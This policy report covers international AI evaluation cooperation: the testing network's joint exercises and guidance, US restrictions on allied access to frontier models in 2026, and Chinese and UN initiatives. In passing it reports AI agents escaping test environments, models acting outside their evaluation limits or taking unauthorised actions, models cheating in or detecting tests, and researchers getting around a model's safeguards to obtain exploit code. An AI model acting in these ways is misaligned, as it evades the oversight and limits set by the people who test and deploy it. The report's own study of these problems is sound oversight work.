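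The other half of the exercise, led by the United Kingdom, tested how much the settings of a hacking test affect its result. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) lists the AI Office and the British and Australian institutes as the three members that ran these tests. They gave two open models 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each, and changed one setting at a time.

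Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect on success, nor did removing one of the agent's tools or doubling the amount of text it could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words). Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, lowered one model's success but not the other's. (The report's closing list of findings names the wrong model here, apparently by mistake.) The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect.

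In the pilot, by contrast, rewriting the prompt had changed a score by more than nine points. Evaluators evidently cannot tell in advance which settings will matter for a given model and test, so Seah and colleagues recommend trying several on a small sample first. Their finding about token budgets may already be out of date, since they warn that a low limit could hide what a more capable model can do.

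Ordinary mistakes also affected the scores. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Signs of technical faults, such as missing files and failed connections, appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In a test of dangerous abilities, such faults make a model look safer than it is.

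### What the members have agreed on

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, where they adopted the Network's present name and made the United Kingdom its coordinator. In February 2026 they published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. In brief, evaluators should:

- decide what an evaluation is for before they design it
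- publish enough about their methods for others to repeat the work
- choose settings that suit the purpose, which may be to find a model's best performance or its usual one
- check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts
- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
- state how uncertain the results are, and test under realistic conditions
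- consider different languages and cultures

Few people would object to these points, but several of them address problems the institutes had run into themselves. If all three had published their settings at the start of the pilot, they would have found the cause of the gap in mathematics much sooner.

The members also listed five questions on which they had not agreed. Four were about what evaluators should do first when money and time are short, how much detail is safe to publish, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The fifth was whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", an account of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. Some evaluators insist on one, while others also want to measure abilities for their own sake.

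Members have since published their own answers to three of these questions, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises those answers. France's institute advises evaluators to ask first whose decision the test will inform and which results would change it. Canada's argues for openness about purpose and method, but would withhold test questions on weapons and cyber-attacks, as well as techniques for defeating safeguards. Singapore's describes how to test a complete system in a realistic setting.

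The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The guide builds on draft guidance from NIST and is for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks and use software to grade the answers.

The guide's most precise advice is on how to divide up the questions. Evaluators who improve their prompt on the same questions they report results on will get an inflated score, like a pupil who has practised on the actual exam paper. The guide suggests using 2 to 5 questions for early experiments, 70 to 80% of the total for improving the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the final score. With a benchmark of 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4, 150 and 46.

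The guide also distinguishes between getting answers from a model and scoring them. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ when the aim is to measure the most each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model can lower another's performance. Evaluators should keep complete logs and record the exact model version, the company that hosted it, the prompts and the settings. They should also compare a sample of the judge's grades with human grades, and check for models that look up the answers or show signs of detecting that they are being tested.

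None of this standardizes the content of a test. In the pilot, the British and American teams could both have followed the guide and still reported scores of 73 and 83 for the same model. Readers could then have seen why the scores differed, which is a real improvement.

The guide also leaves out agents, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of whether a model helps people do harm. It does not cover how likely a model is to misbehave, how to write a new test, or how to interpret a result. It was therefore of little direct help with the problem that worried governments most that summer, which was agents escaping from their test environments. The members plan to work on agents next.

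### From a shared method to an accepted test

In the earlier example of a developer that wants Japanese officials to accept a French laboratory's cyber-attack test, the Network's work covers only part of what the officials would need.

| Step | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared good practice | The February consensus and the July guide | Guidance on agents and safeguards |
| An exact procedure | Shared software and some shared tasks | Agreed prompts, number of attempts, budgets and scoring for each test |
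| A formal standard | NIST's draft guidance | Adoption by a body such as ISO/IEC |
| Proof that laboratories get the same results | Three joint exercises | Regular comparisons and a way to accredit laboratories |
| Access to the same model | Open models, which most of the joint tests used | Assured access to closed frontier models |
| Legal acceptance | Nothing from the Network | Laws or agreements that let officials rely on a foreign test |

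The route to a formal standard is the clearest. CAISI, the American member, has instructions to help industry develop voluntary standards, and it contributed its draft guidance to the Network's discussions. The guide notes that the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. A developer that has signed the Code could cite the guide as evidence that its evaluators worked properly. The AI Office would not have to accept that evidence, but dismissing it would be awkward because the Office helped write the guide.

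Proving that laboratories' results agree will probably take longer. In other industries, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, compares their results and looks into any that stand out. Accreditation bodies use these comparisons, along with inspections under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025, to decide which laboratories to trust. The pilot worked in much the same way, with Llama as the sample. But it involved only three institutes and simple questions, and the institutes still needed weekly meetings to reconcile their results. Frontier models also change so often that a laboratory would have to prove its reliability repeatedly.

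The laboratories also have to test the same model. Companies that host a model can configure it in ways that change its abilities, so two laboratories may unknowingly test different versions. A foreign institute may not get the newest model at all, as American limits on allied access showed in 2026.

Governments could start recognizing each other's test results before laboratories agree perfectly, beginning with the clear cases and expanding as the methods improve. Suppose Japan restricts any model that completes more than half of the tasks in a hacking test, and results from good laboratories differ by up to 5 percentage points because of their methods (both figures are invented). Japan could rely on a French result of 20% or 80%, and would have to repeat the test only if the French result fell between 45% and 55%.

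The guide's distinction between getting answers and scoring them also suggests a way to keep laboratories that share a test from all missing the same flaws. Governments could agree on the tasks and the scoring, let each laboratory try its own prompts, and then use the highest valid score. This would make sense for dangerous abilities, since an attacker would also keep trying until something worked. In the pilot's reading test, governments would have used the American score of 82.7 rather than an average of the three scores.

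Legal acceptance is the step the Network can influence least, because only governments and legislatures can change the law. Officials in Tokyo could find the French report entirely convincing and still have no legal basis for using it in place of their own test.

### Politics and the change of name

People who favour technical cooperation often argue that it can survive changes of government because it avoids the most divisive questions. A week after the San Francisco meeting, Hersey (2024) was already asking, in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, whether politics in Washington and London would hamper the Network. The Biden administration, which had founded the Network, was about to leave office.

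The Network survived. All ten members, including the United States, were still listed in July 2026, and CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting under President Trump. American staff took no part in the third exercise, but the other members used a version of a hacking benchmark that CAISI had prepared.

Cooperation has become less substantial, however. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts only three published joint exercises as of November 2026, so the members have apparently published no new one since July 2025. They have mainly produced guidance instead, which takes fewer resources and is less likely to embarrass anyone. The American government also gives an openly political reason for taking part. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI participates to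 promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

The Network has also never had to report a damaging finding about an important product. Its reports on the second and third exercises do not show which model got which score, and the summary of the second warns readers not to treat its results as a sign that any system is unsafe. If a joint test found that a leading American model could help someone attack a power grid, the members would have to decide whether to publish the result, and the American government might well object. Until something like that happens, it is hard to know how much political pressure the cooperation can withstand.

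Critics see the new name as a retreat. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) notes that it followed similar changes at the British and American institutes. In 2026, NIST's AI Safety Consortium also became the Artificial Intelligence Consortium and took on AI innovation and adoption as goals (The National, 2026). The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, explains the Network's new name by saying that it has refocused to reflect its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The same announcement presents public trust mainly as a way to speed up AI adoption.

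The Network's work has changed less than its name, so the new name alone is weak evidence of a change in focus. Its first joint test, run under the old name, used school mathematics. Since the renaming, members have kept working on how to detect models that cheat in tests, which matters a great deal for safety.

The members' failure to agree on whether evaluations need a risk model is better evidence of a retreat, because an organisation devoted to preventing harm would normally begin by asking how harm might happen. The members also started their guidance with ordinary benchmarks rather than safeguards or agents, though this could be because new evaluators usually begin with benchmarks and they are the easiest subject to agree on. The critics will have a weaker case if the promised guidance on agents covers how to contain them and how to tell whether they might escape control.

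### A club of ten

The Network represents 35 countries if all the EU's member states are counted. China, India and Brazil are not among them, and Kenya is the only African member. Critics doubt that such a group can set standards for the world.

Adan and colleagues add that membership does not guarantee influence. They examined the published role of every institute in the three joint exercises and asked who designed the tests and who controlled the computers, models and money needed to run them. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's staff graded responses in the second exercise, and in the third they wrote ten new tasks on fraud and the tools for them. The reports list them as co-authors but contain no record of them running a model.

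The same researchers studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found a similar pattern. Local teams often supplied languages, data and ideas, while foreign institutions controlled the equipment and the framework. Teams that designed their own tests but did not control their resources were at most partly independent. Adan and colleagues want partners to have a say in priorities, methods and publication, and to have resources that last beyond a single project.

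Their evidence comes from documents, so it could miss unrecorded work, and they acknowledge that it does not show whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. It also makes sense to divide some of the labour when one institute already has the software running. Wealth does not fully explain who designs the tests, since they describe the EU's AI Office as running tests that others had designed. But Kenya would gain little from mutual recognition if it could only accept other countries' tests and never offer its own.

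Narrow membership also affects what the tests measure. Around 90% of native Cantonese speakers live in south and southeast China, but a Canadian institute wrote the Cantonese prompts and graded the answers by Canadian norms. Canada also ran the Farsi tests, and a single person evaluated the responses in the second exercise. Both teams acknowledged these limits. An institute in Hong Kong or Tehran would probably have written different questions.

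The Network's ten members can still have a lot of influence because, like the G7, they are home to most leading developers outside China. But formal international standards pass through ISO/IEC committees, where China is very active, so the Network cannot turn a method it drafts into a world standard without the support of countries that had no part in writing it. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence will make that support harder to win.

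Using the Network's methods is much easier than joining it. Inspect and its Singaporean counterpart, Moonshot, are open source, and the best-practice guide is public. A Chinese or Brazilian laboratory could already repeat the Network's test on an open model and publish the score. A large difference from the members' scores would be worth investigating, regardless of who found it.

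## American limits on allied access to frontier models in 2026

Allied institutes that agree on how to run a cyber-attack test may still be unable to run it because they cannot get access to the model. Most of the Network's joint tests avoided this by using models that anyone can download. But a few American companies control the most capable models, and the US government twice moved to limit allies' access to them in 2026. In June it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users of its two newest models. In September it reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI, the British institute, until American officials had examined them. Both measures ended within weeks.

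### How American officials get the first look

CAISI tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weakened safeguards or none, so that evaluators can measure the model's full capabilities. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

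President Trump added a second channel on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber-attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

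The order gives the US government access to a model before any other outside organisation, including banks or power companies that want it early to fix their own systems, though people often describe this as access 30 days before public release. The order does not mention allied governments. Unless officials accept an allied institute as a trusted partner, it could get access after American utilities as well as American intelligence agencies.

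The order also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for new models. This promise is limited, because it leaves the government's powers under other laws unchanged. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out the opposite weakness, that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to join or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

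Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the testing framework by their August deadline. It covers only closed models, which developers keep under their own control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). The government had not published the framework a month later, when groups from the left and right jointly asked to see it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

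The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, because the agency both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Publishing these criteria would help allies more than changing the NSA's role, since AISI could then learn how to qualify.

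### The June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix software flaws. AISI and the US government helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

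On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, saying it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order made no exception for allies, for foreigners in the United States or for Anthropic's foreign employees.

Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone, including Americans. It explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and that it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A billing address does not reveal citizenship, and foreign staff may share an American firm's account.

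The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the freely available Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an interest in playing down the problem, but anyone with access to those models could check its claim. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also led to more refusals of harmless coding requests.

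Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the government's export-control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said that officials had assessed the danger of letting the model spread themselves, and that the order did not need review by other departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. But people close to the matter said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch only days before its release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

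The legal basis was also doubtful. The department regularly sends private letters requiring licences for particular exports, such as chip-making equipment for China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called this one's breadth unprecedented. When a customer in London sends Fable a question, the model's weights stay on the provider's computers and only an answer crosses the border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this counts as an export, partly because the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could argue that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company sued on 23 June, but the government has since lifted the controls, so the courts may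 never rule on the question.

Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, sought an exemption, but Britain's long intelligence partnership with the United States evidently did not secure one. A source close to Trump told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials indicated that they would probably lift the restriction for every country or for none, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

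In late June the administration requested, but did not order, that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* described this as the first such request before a launch. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the restriction and the reason for it. OpenAI executives noted that the voluntary framework in the June order did not exist yet, according to University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. With Anthropic's models still restricted, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary route.

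The government relaxed its controls in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Every organisation on the list was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June, Lutnick lifted the controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic and the government discussed who should get it.

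Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It made no equivalent promises to allied governments. The US government therefore came out of the episode with better access than before, while its allies learned how quickly they could lose theirs.

### AISI loses its early access, then regains it

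AISI had tested leading models before release since soon after its creation in 2023. In April 2026 it found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 when Anthropic released it on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had received the model.

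The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier. At that point, the Mythos decision could have been an isolated case.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them, according to The Next Web's *White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold AI models* (2026). An unnamed senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Two days before the report, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could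 withhold new AI models*, took these to be among the models affected.

If this was always the policy, it still allowed AISI to test GPT-6 Astra before release. The public evidence does not show whether American officials finished early that time or applied the policy more strictly afterwards.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had dropped the request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Trump's representatives and both companies did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that AISI would keep testing the most powerful models before release. He said he was "very confident" about access to the latest models but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according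 to The Next Web's *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026).

| Event | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| June order to Anthropic | The letter, which Bloomberg published; Anthropic's statements; Kessler's testimony | The department's own agencies had approved Fable |
| Britain's request for an exemption | Narayan's public comments on what the ban meant for defence | The "zero chance" reply |
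| Limits on GPT-5.6 | OpenAI said it acted at the administration's request | "Mythos-like" abilities were the reason |
| AISI's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director acknowledged it; Anthropic said the model was only for "a set of U.S. organizations" | British officials feared a wider protectionist shift |
| September request about AISI | Both companies declined to comment | An American official described it and a British official confirmed it |
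| October reversal | Narayan said that testing would continue | The White House withdrew its request |

The September request is fairly credible even without a document, because officials from two governments with different interests confirmed it. Its exact terms are less certain. Nobody has published how long the American review was supposed to take or whether AISI would have received the models before the public did.

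Those terms matter because giving American officials access first can easily turn into giving access only to them. If American officials use their full 30 days and AISI needs 14 days for its own tests (a hypothetical figure), AISI finishes with 16 days to spare when both start on the same day. If AISI has to wait until the Americans finish, the developer must either delay the release by two weeks or release the model without the British results. Only 12 weeks separated Mythos 5 from Mythos 5.1, so a two-week delay would use up a sixth of a model's time as the newest version. Few companies would accept that voluntarily, especially with a competitor about to launch.

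### The security case for limits

A model that finds software flaws quickly helps both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Defenders with a month's head start can repair many weaknesses before an attacker has the same tool. The official who spoke to Politico said the White House wanted American systems to be secure before companies shared new models with partners. AISI's own results for Mythos support the view that such models pose a real danger.

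Wider access also gives thieves more places to steal a model from. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Testers often need a version without safeguards, which would be especially valuable to a thief.

These arguments justify limits on general access better than they justify excluding AISI. A few cleared British officials could test a model on the developer's own secure computers without the weights leaving the building. They would still learn secrets, but Britain and the United States already share far more sensitive intelligence than the results of a hacking test. Nationality is also a crude test of risk, since a ban based on it blocks harmless foreign users but not American criminals.

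Limits also lose their value once rivals have similar models. The Chinese company Moonshot later released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* quotes a warning from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser: "This is how you lose the AI race." One benchmark does not prove that Kimi K3 is as good at hacking. Even so, the American head start is temporary, and it justifies the diplomatic harm only if defenders use it.

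### What the limits cost

Fable 5 had been available for only three days when access ended, so few organisations could have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Some accounts therefore exaggerate the immediate damage, including The Next Web's description of British hospitals and financial firms losing a tool they had built into their work.

Cyber defence suffered more where allies had negotiated for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not begin testing Mythos 5 until September, when Anthropic had already released a newer version that ENISA could not use. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter against the June order because it hampered the search for software flaws.

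American defenders can do part of this work for everyone, since fixing a widely used web browser protects people in every country. They cannot easily do it for a British ministry's network, which has its own software and settings. Narayan said two British pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. A country without such models would probably find fewer of its weaknesses, or find them later than an attacker would.

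The damage to trust may last much longer than the restrictions did. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June order to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama assured Americans that one surveillance programme did not apply to them, which alarmed people in other countries. The government later made its surveillance more transparent, but Europe's highest court still struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States. The June order also sorted people by nationality, and it restricted allies along with adversaries.

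Kerry also thinks the order undermined the administration's plan to get the world to adopt American AI. Chinese developers are the most likely to benefit, because their open models keep working even if a foreign government later restricts access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models and that a group of British companies has announced plans for a sovereign frontier model.

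No source estimates lost American sales, and some of the evidence predates the order. Kerry counts 46 countries with publicly funded projects to build their own AI, but most must have started before the order, and Britain already had a £500 million fund for domestic developers. The order strengthened the case for those projects without giving them the money or chips to match Anthropic.

It also makes American-led cooperation, such as the standards body proposed at Évian, less attractive. In the earlier example of two governments choosing a common test, Europe gave up its own test, worth 3, for an American one worth 2 because model access added 2 more. If Europe thinks that access has a 40% chance of lasting, the access is worth 0.8. The American offer then totals 2.8, less than the 3 Europe gets from keeping its own test.

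### What AISI can do without a right to test

AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the company offers access and the US government allows it. Anthropic's willingness to cooperate was of little use to AISI if the government objected. The government's change of position in October does not oblige any company to offer access.

Without early access, AISI can still test open models, improve its methods and examine closed models after release. In August its staff caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. But tests of a model's public version mostly measure its safeguards. Someone testing Fable 5 would learn rather little about what Mythos 5 could do, although the underlying model is the same. An attacker might also find any dangerous flaw that AISI discovers only after release.

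The United States would also lose a second check on frontier models, since AISI can catch problems that CAISI misses. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

An institute that can lose access to models also has a reason to soften its findings. There is no evidence that AISI has done so, or that its criticism of Anthropic's agents had anything to do with its losing access to Mythos 5.1. But readers of its reports could not tell if it had left something out.

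Critics draw different lessons from the dispute. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks a British AI strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years is "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, says an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth". He wants testing to be mandatory.

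Mandatory testing would deal with only one of the two permissions. If British law required a test before release and American law forbade the developer to supply the model, the developer could not obey both and still sell in Britain. It would probably leave the British market, which is much smaller than the American one. The EU has the same problem, because the AI Office's legal powers are hard to use on a model that its developer offers only to American organisations. RUSI adds that developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator. If AISI became a regulator, it might lose some of the informal cooperation it now has.

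Britain renewed its AI security partnership with Canada on 13 October, the day after Narayan's announcement. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) lists work on compatible standards and the exchange of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The two countries' institutes will hold regular exchanges on evaluation methods and explore staff swaps and coordinated tests. The announcement does not mention access to models, and neither government can promise the other access to future models like Mythos.

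### What a binding access agreement would need to say

The agreement would have to bind the US government, because the next export order would override a contract made only with a developer. Each developer would also need a matching contract with AISI or a legal duty to cooperate, because it could refuse if only governments were bound. The table lists proposed terms to address the problems of 2026.

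| Subject | Problem in 2026 | Possible term |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | The NSA's threshold is secret | The US tells AISI in confidence whenever a model crosses it |
| Timing | American officials wanted to finish first | Both institutes start on the same day, at least 14 days before any release |
| Version | Safeguards can hide what a model can do | AISI gets the same version as CAISI, including one with reduced safeguards |
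| Legal permission | The June order covered all foreign nationals | AISI's named staff have a standing exemption from export licences |
| Security | More copies mean more chances of theft | Testing takes place on systems that both governments approve |
| Suspension | Lutnick could change the list of approved users at any time | Written security reasons, and access resumes after 14 days unless a joint panel agrees otherwise |
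| Results | AISI may find a danger that CAISI missed | Both governments and the developer see the findings before release |

*Suggested terms; the time limits are illustrative.*

Legal permission would be the easiest to arrange. Lutnick's June letter exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement, and he could have included AISI. Future orders could routinely include a similar exemption for allied testers.

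Suspension would be much harder to negotiate. The United States would want to act at once if it discovered a spy at AISI or a serious flaw in a model. Britain would want to stop Washington from using access as leverage in unrelated quarrels, which is a realistic worry. After the Mythos 5.1 report, the American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might get software earlier if it regulated online speech less. A common scale for jailbreak severity, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, could help the two sides agree on what justifies a suspension. The draft would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak behind the June order would have scored low on the first measure.

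Britain would have to offer something in return, such as AISI's testing capacity and a promise to keep its findings confidential until the developer had fixed any flaws. A future president could still withdraw from a binding agreement. Anthropic's customers had no notice in June, so a required notice period of a year would at least give Britain time to make other plans.

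## China's AI organisation, the United Nations dialogue and US–China talks

An agreement that secured AISI's access to American models would not cover Chinese ones. Several AI models acted outside the limits of their safety evaluations in the summer of 2026. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists the Chinese model Kimi K3 among them, along with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

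Allied standards reach Chinese developers only partly. The EU's AI Act applies to a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, and any institute can download and test a Chinese open model. But agents can escape during testing, before the model is released, when only the Chinese government has authority over a laboratory in China.

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to figures from a UN scientific panel that Tanner and colleagues cite. A standard that American developers followed would therefore cover most of the world's capacity to train frontier models, but it would not cover strong Chinese models such as Kimi K3.

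### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is setting up its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025. President Xi Jinping promoted it later that year at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' sessions. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026, and that the headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

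WAICO has more founding members than the Network or the G7, but at least 164 of the UN's 193 member states did not join at the signing. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for deeper cooperation on innovation. Members can pursue that purpose without testing models, reporting incidents or respecting any limit on risk, so WAICO is not yet a rival source of safety standards.

It could become one. At the same conference, China's economic planning agency released an action plan for AI cooperation in eight areas, including security governance. The agency also published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries, which is probably closer to what many governments want from such an organisation.

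In Geneva in July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and their capacity to evaluate models. This project is the nearest Chinese counterpart to the Network's joint tests. An institute could take part without its government joining WAICO, so Chinese and allied evaluators may find it easier to work together there than in WAICO.

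### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

The United Nations, where every country has a seat, approaches AI through a scientific panel and a political dialogue. The panel has 40 members from all five UN regions. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel argues in its first report that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. For example, it estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control agents lag behind. At that rate, the tasks would grow roughly three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next. The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

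They presented the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, this was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, companies, researchers and civil society. Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global system of AI governance and for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. The EU's representative warned of a race to the bottom. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke mainly about adoption and economic growth.

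The organisers had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. Only governments gave the top rank to capacity-building, which means help with things like training, infrastructure and skilled officials. Most other groups ranked safety first.

The governments' ranking makes sense, because most of them have no frontier developer to regulate. A government with few data centres and a handful of AI specialists can hardly influence whether an AI agent escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco, but it can train teachers, doctors and regulators. The ranking doesn't mean these governments reject safety. The panel's report attributes the "AI divide" partly to unequal capacity to influence how AI develops, and a country that cannot test a model has to rely on others' assurances that it is safe.

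Allies who want their test methods to spread could therefore offer laboratories and training along with them. So far they have offered less than developing countries want, as Kenya's limited role in the Network's exercises showed. China's emphasis on applications and open models is closer to these governments' first priority. If WAICO provides those applications and models, members may later adopt Chinese standards because they already use Chinese systems.

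At the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, more than one expert saw the dialogue as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found its discussion abstract. The dialogue's future is uncertain because the General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, whereas the panel has a three-year mandate.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

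The United States and China held a round of official AI talks in Geneva in 2024. Late that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*.

Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to open a government dialogue on AI (Zhu, 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table*). That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, republished from Forbes).

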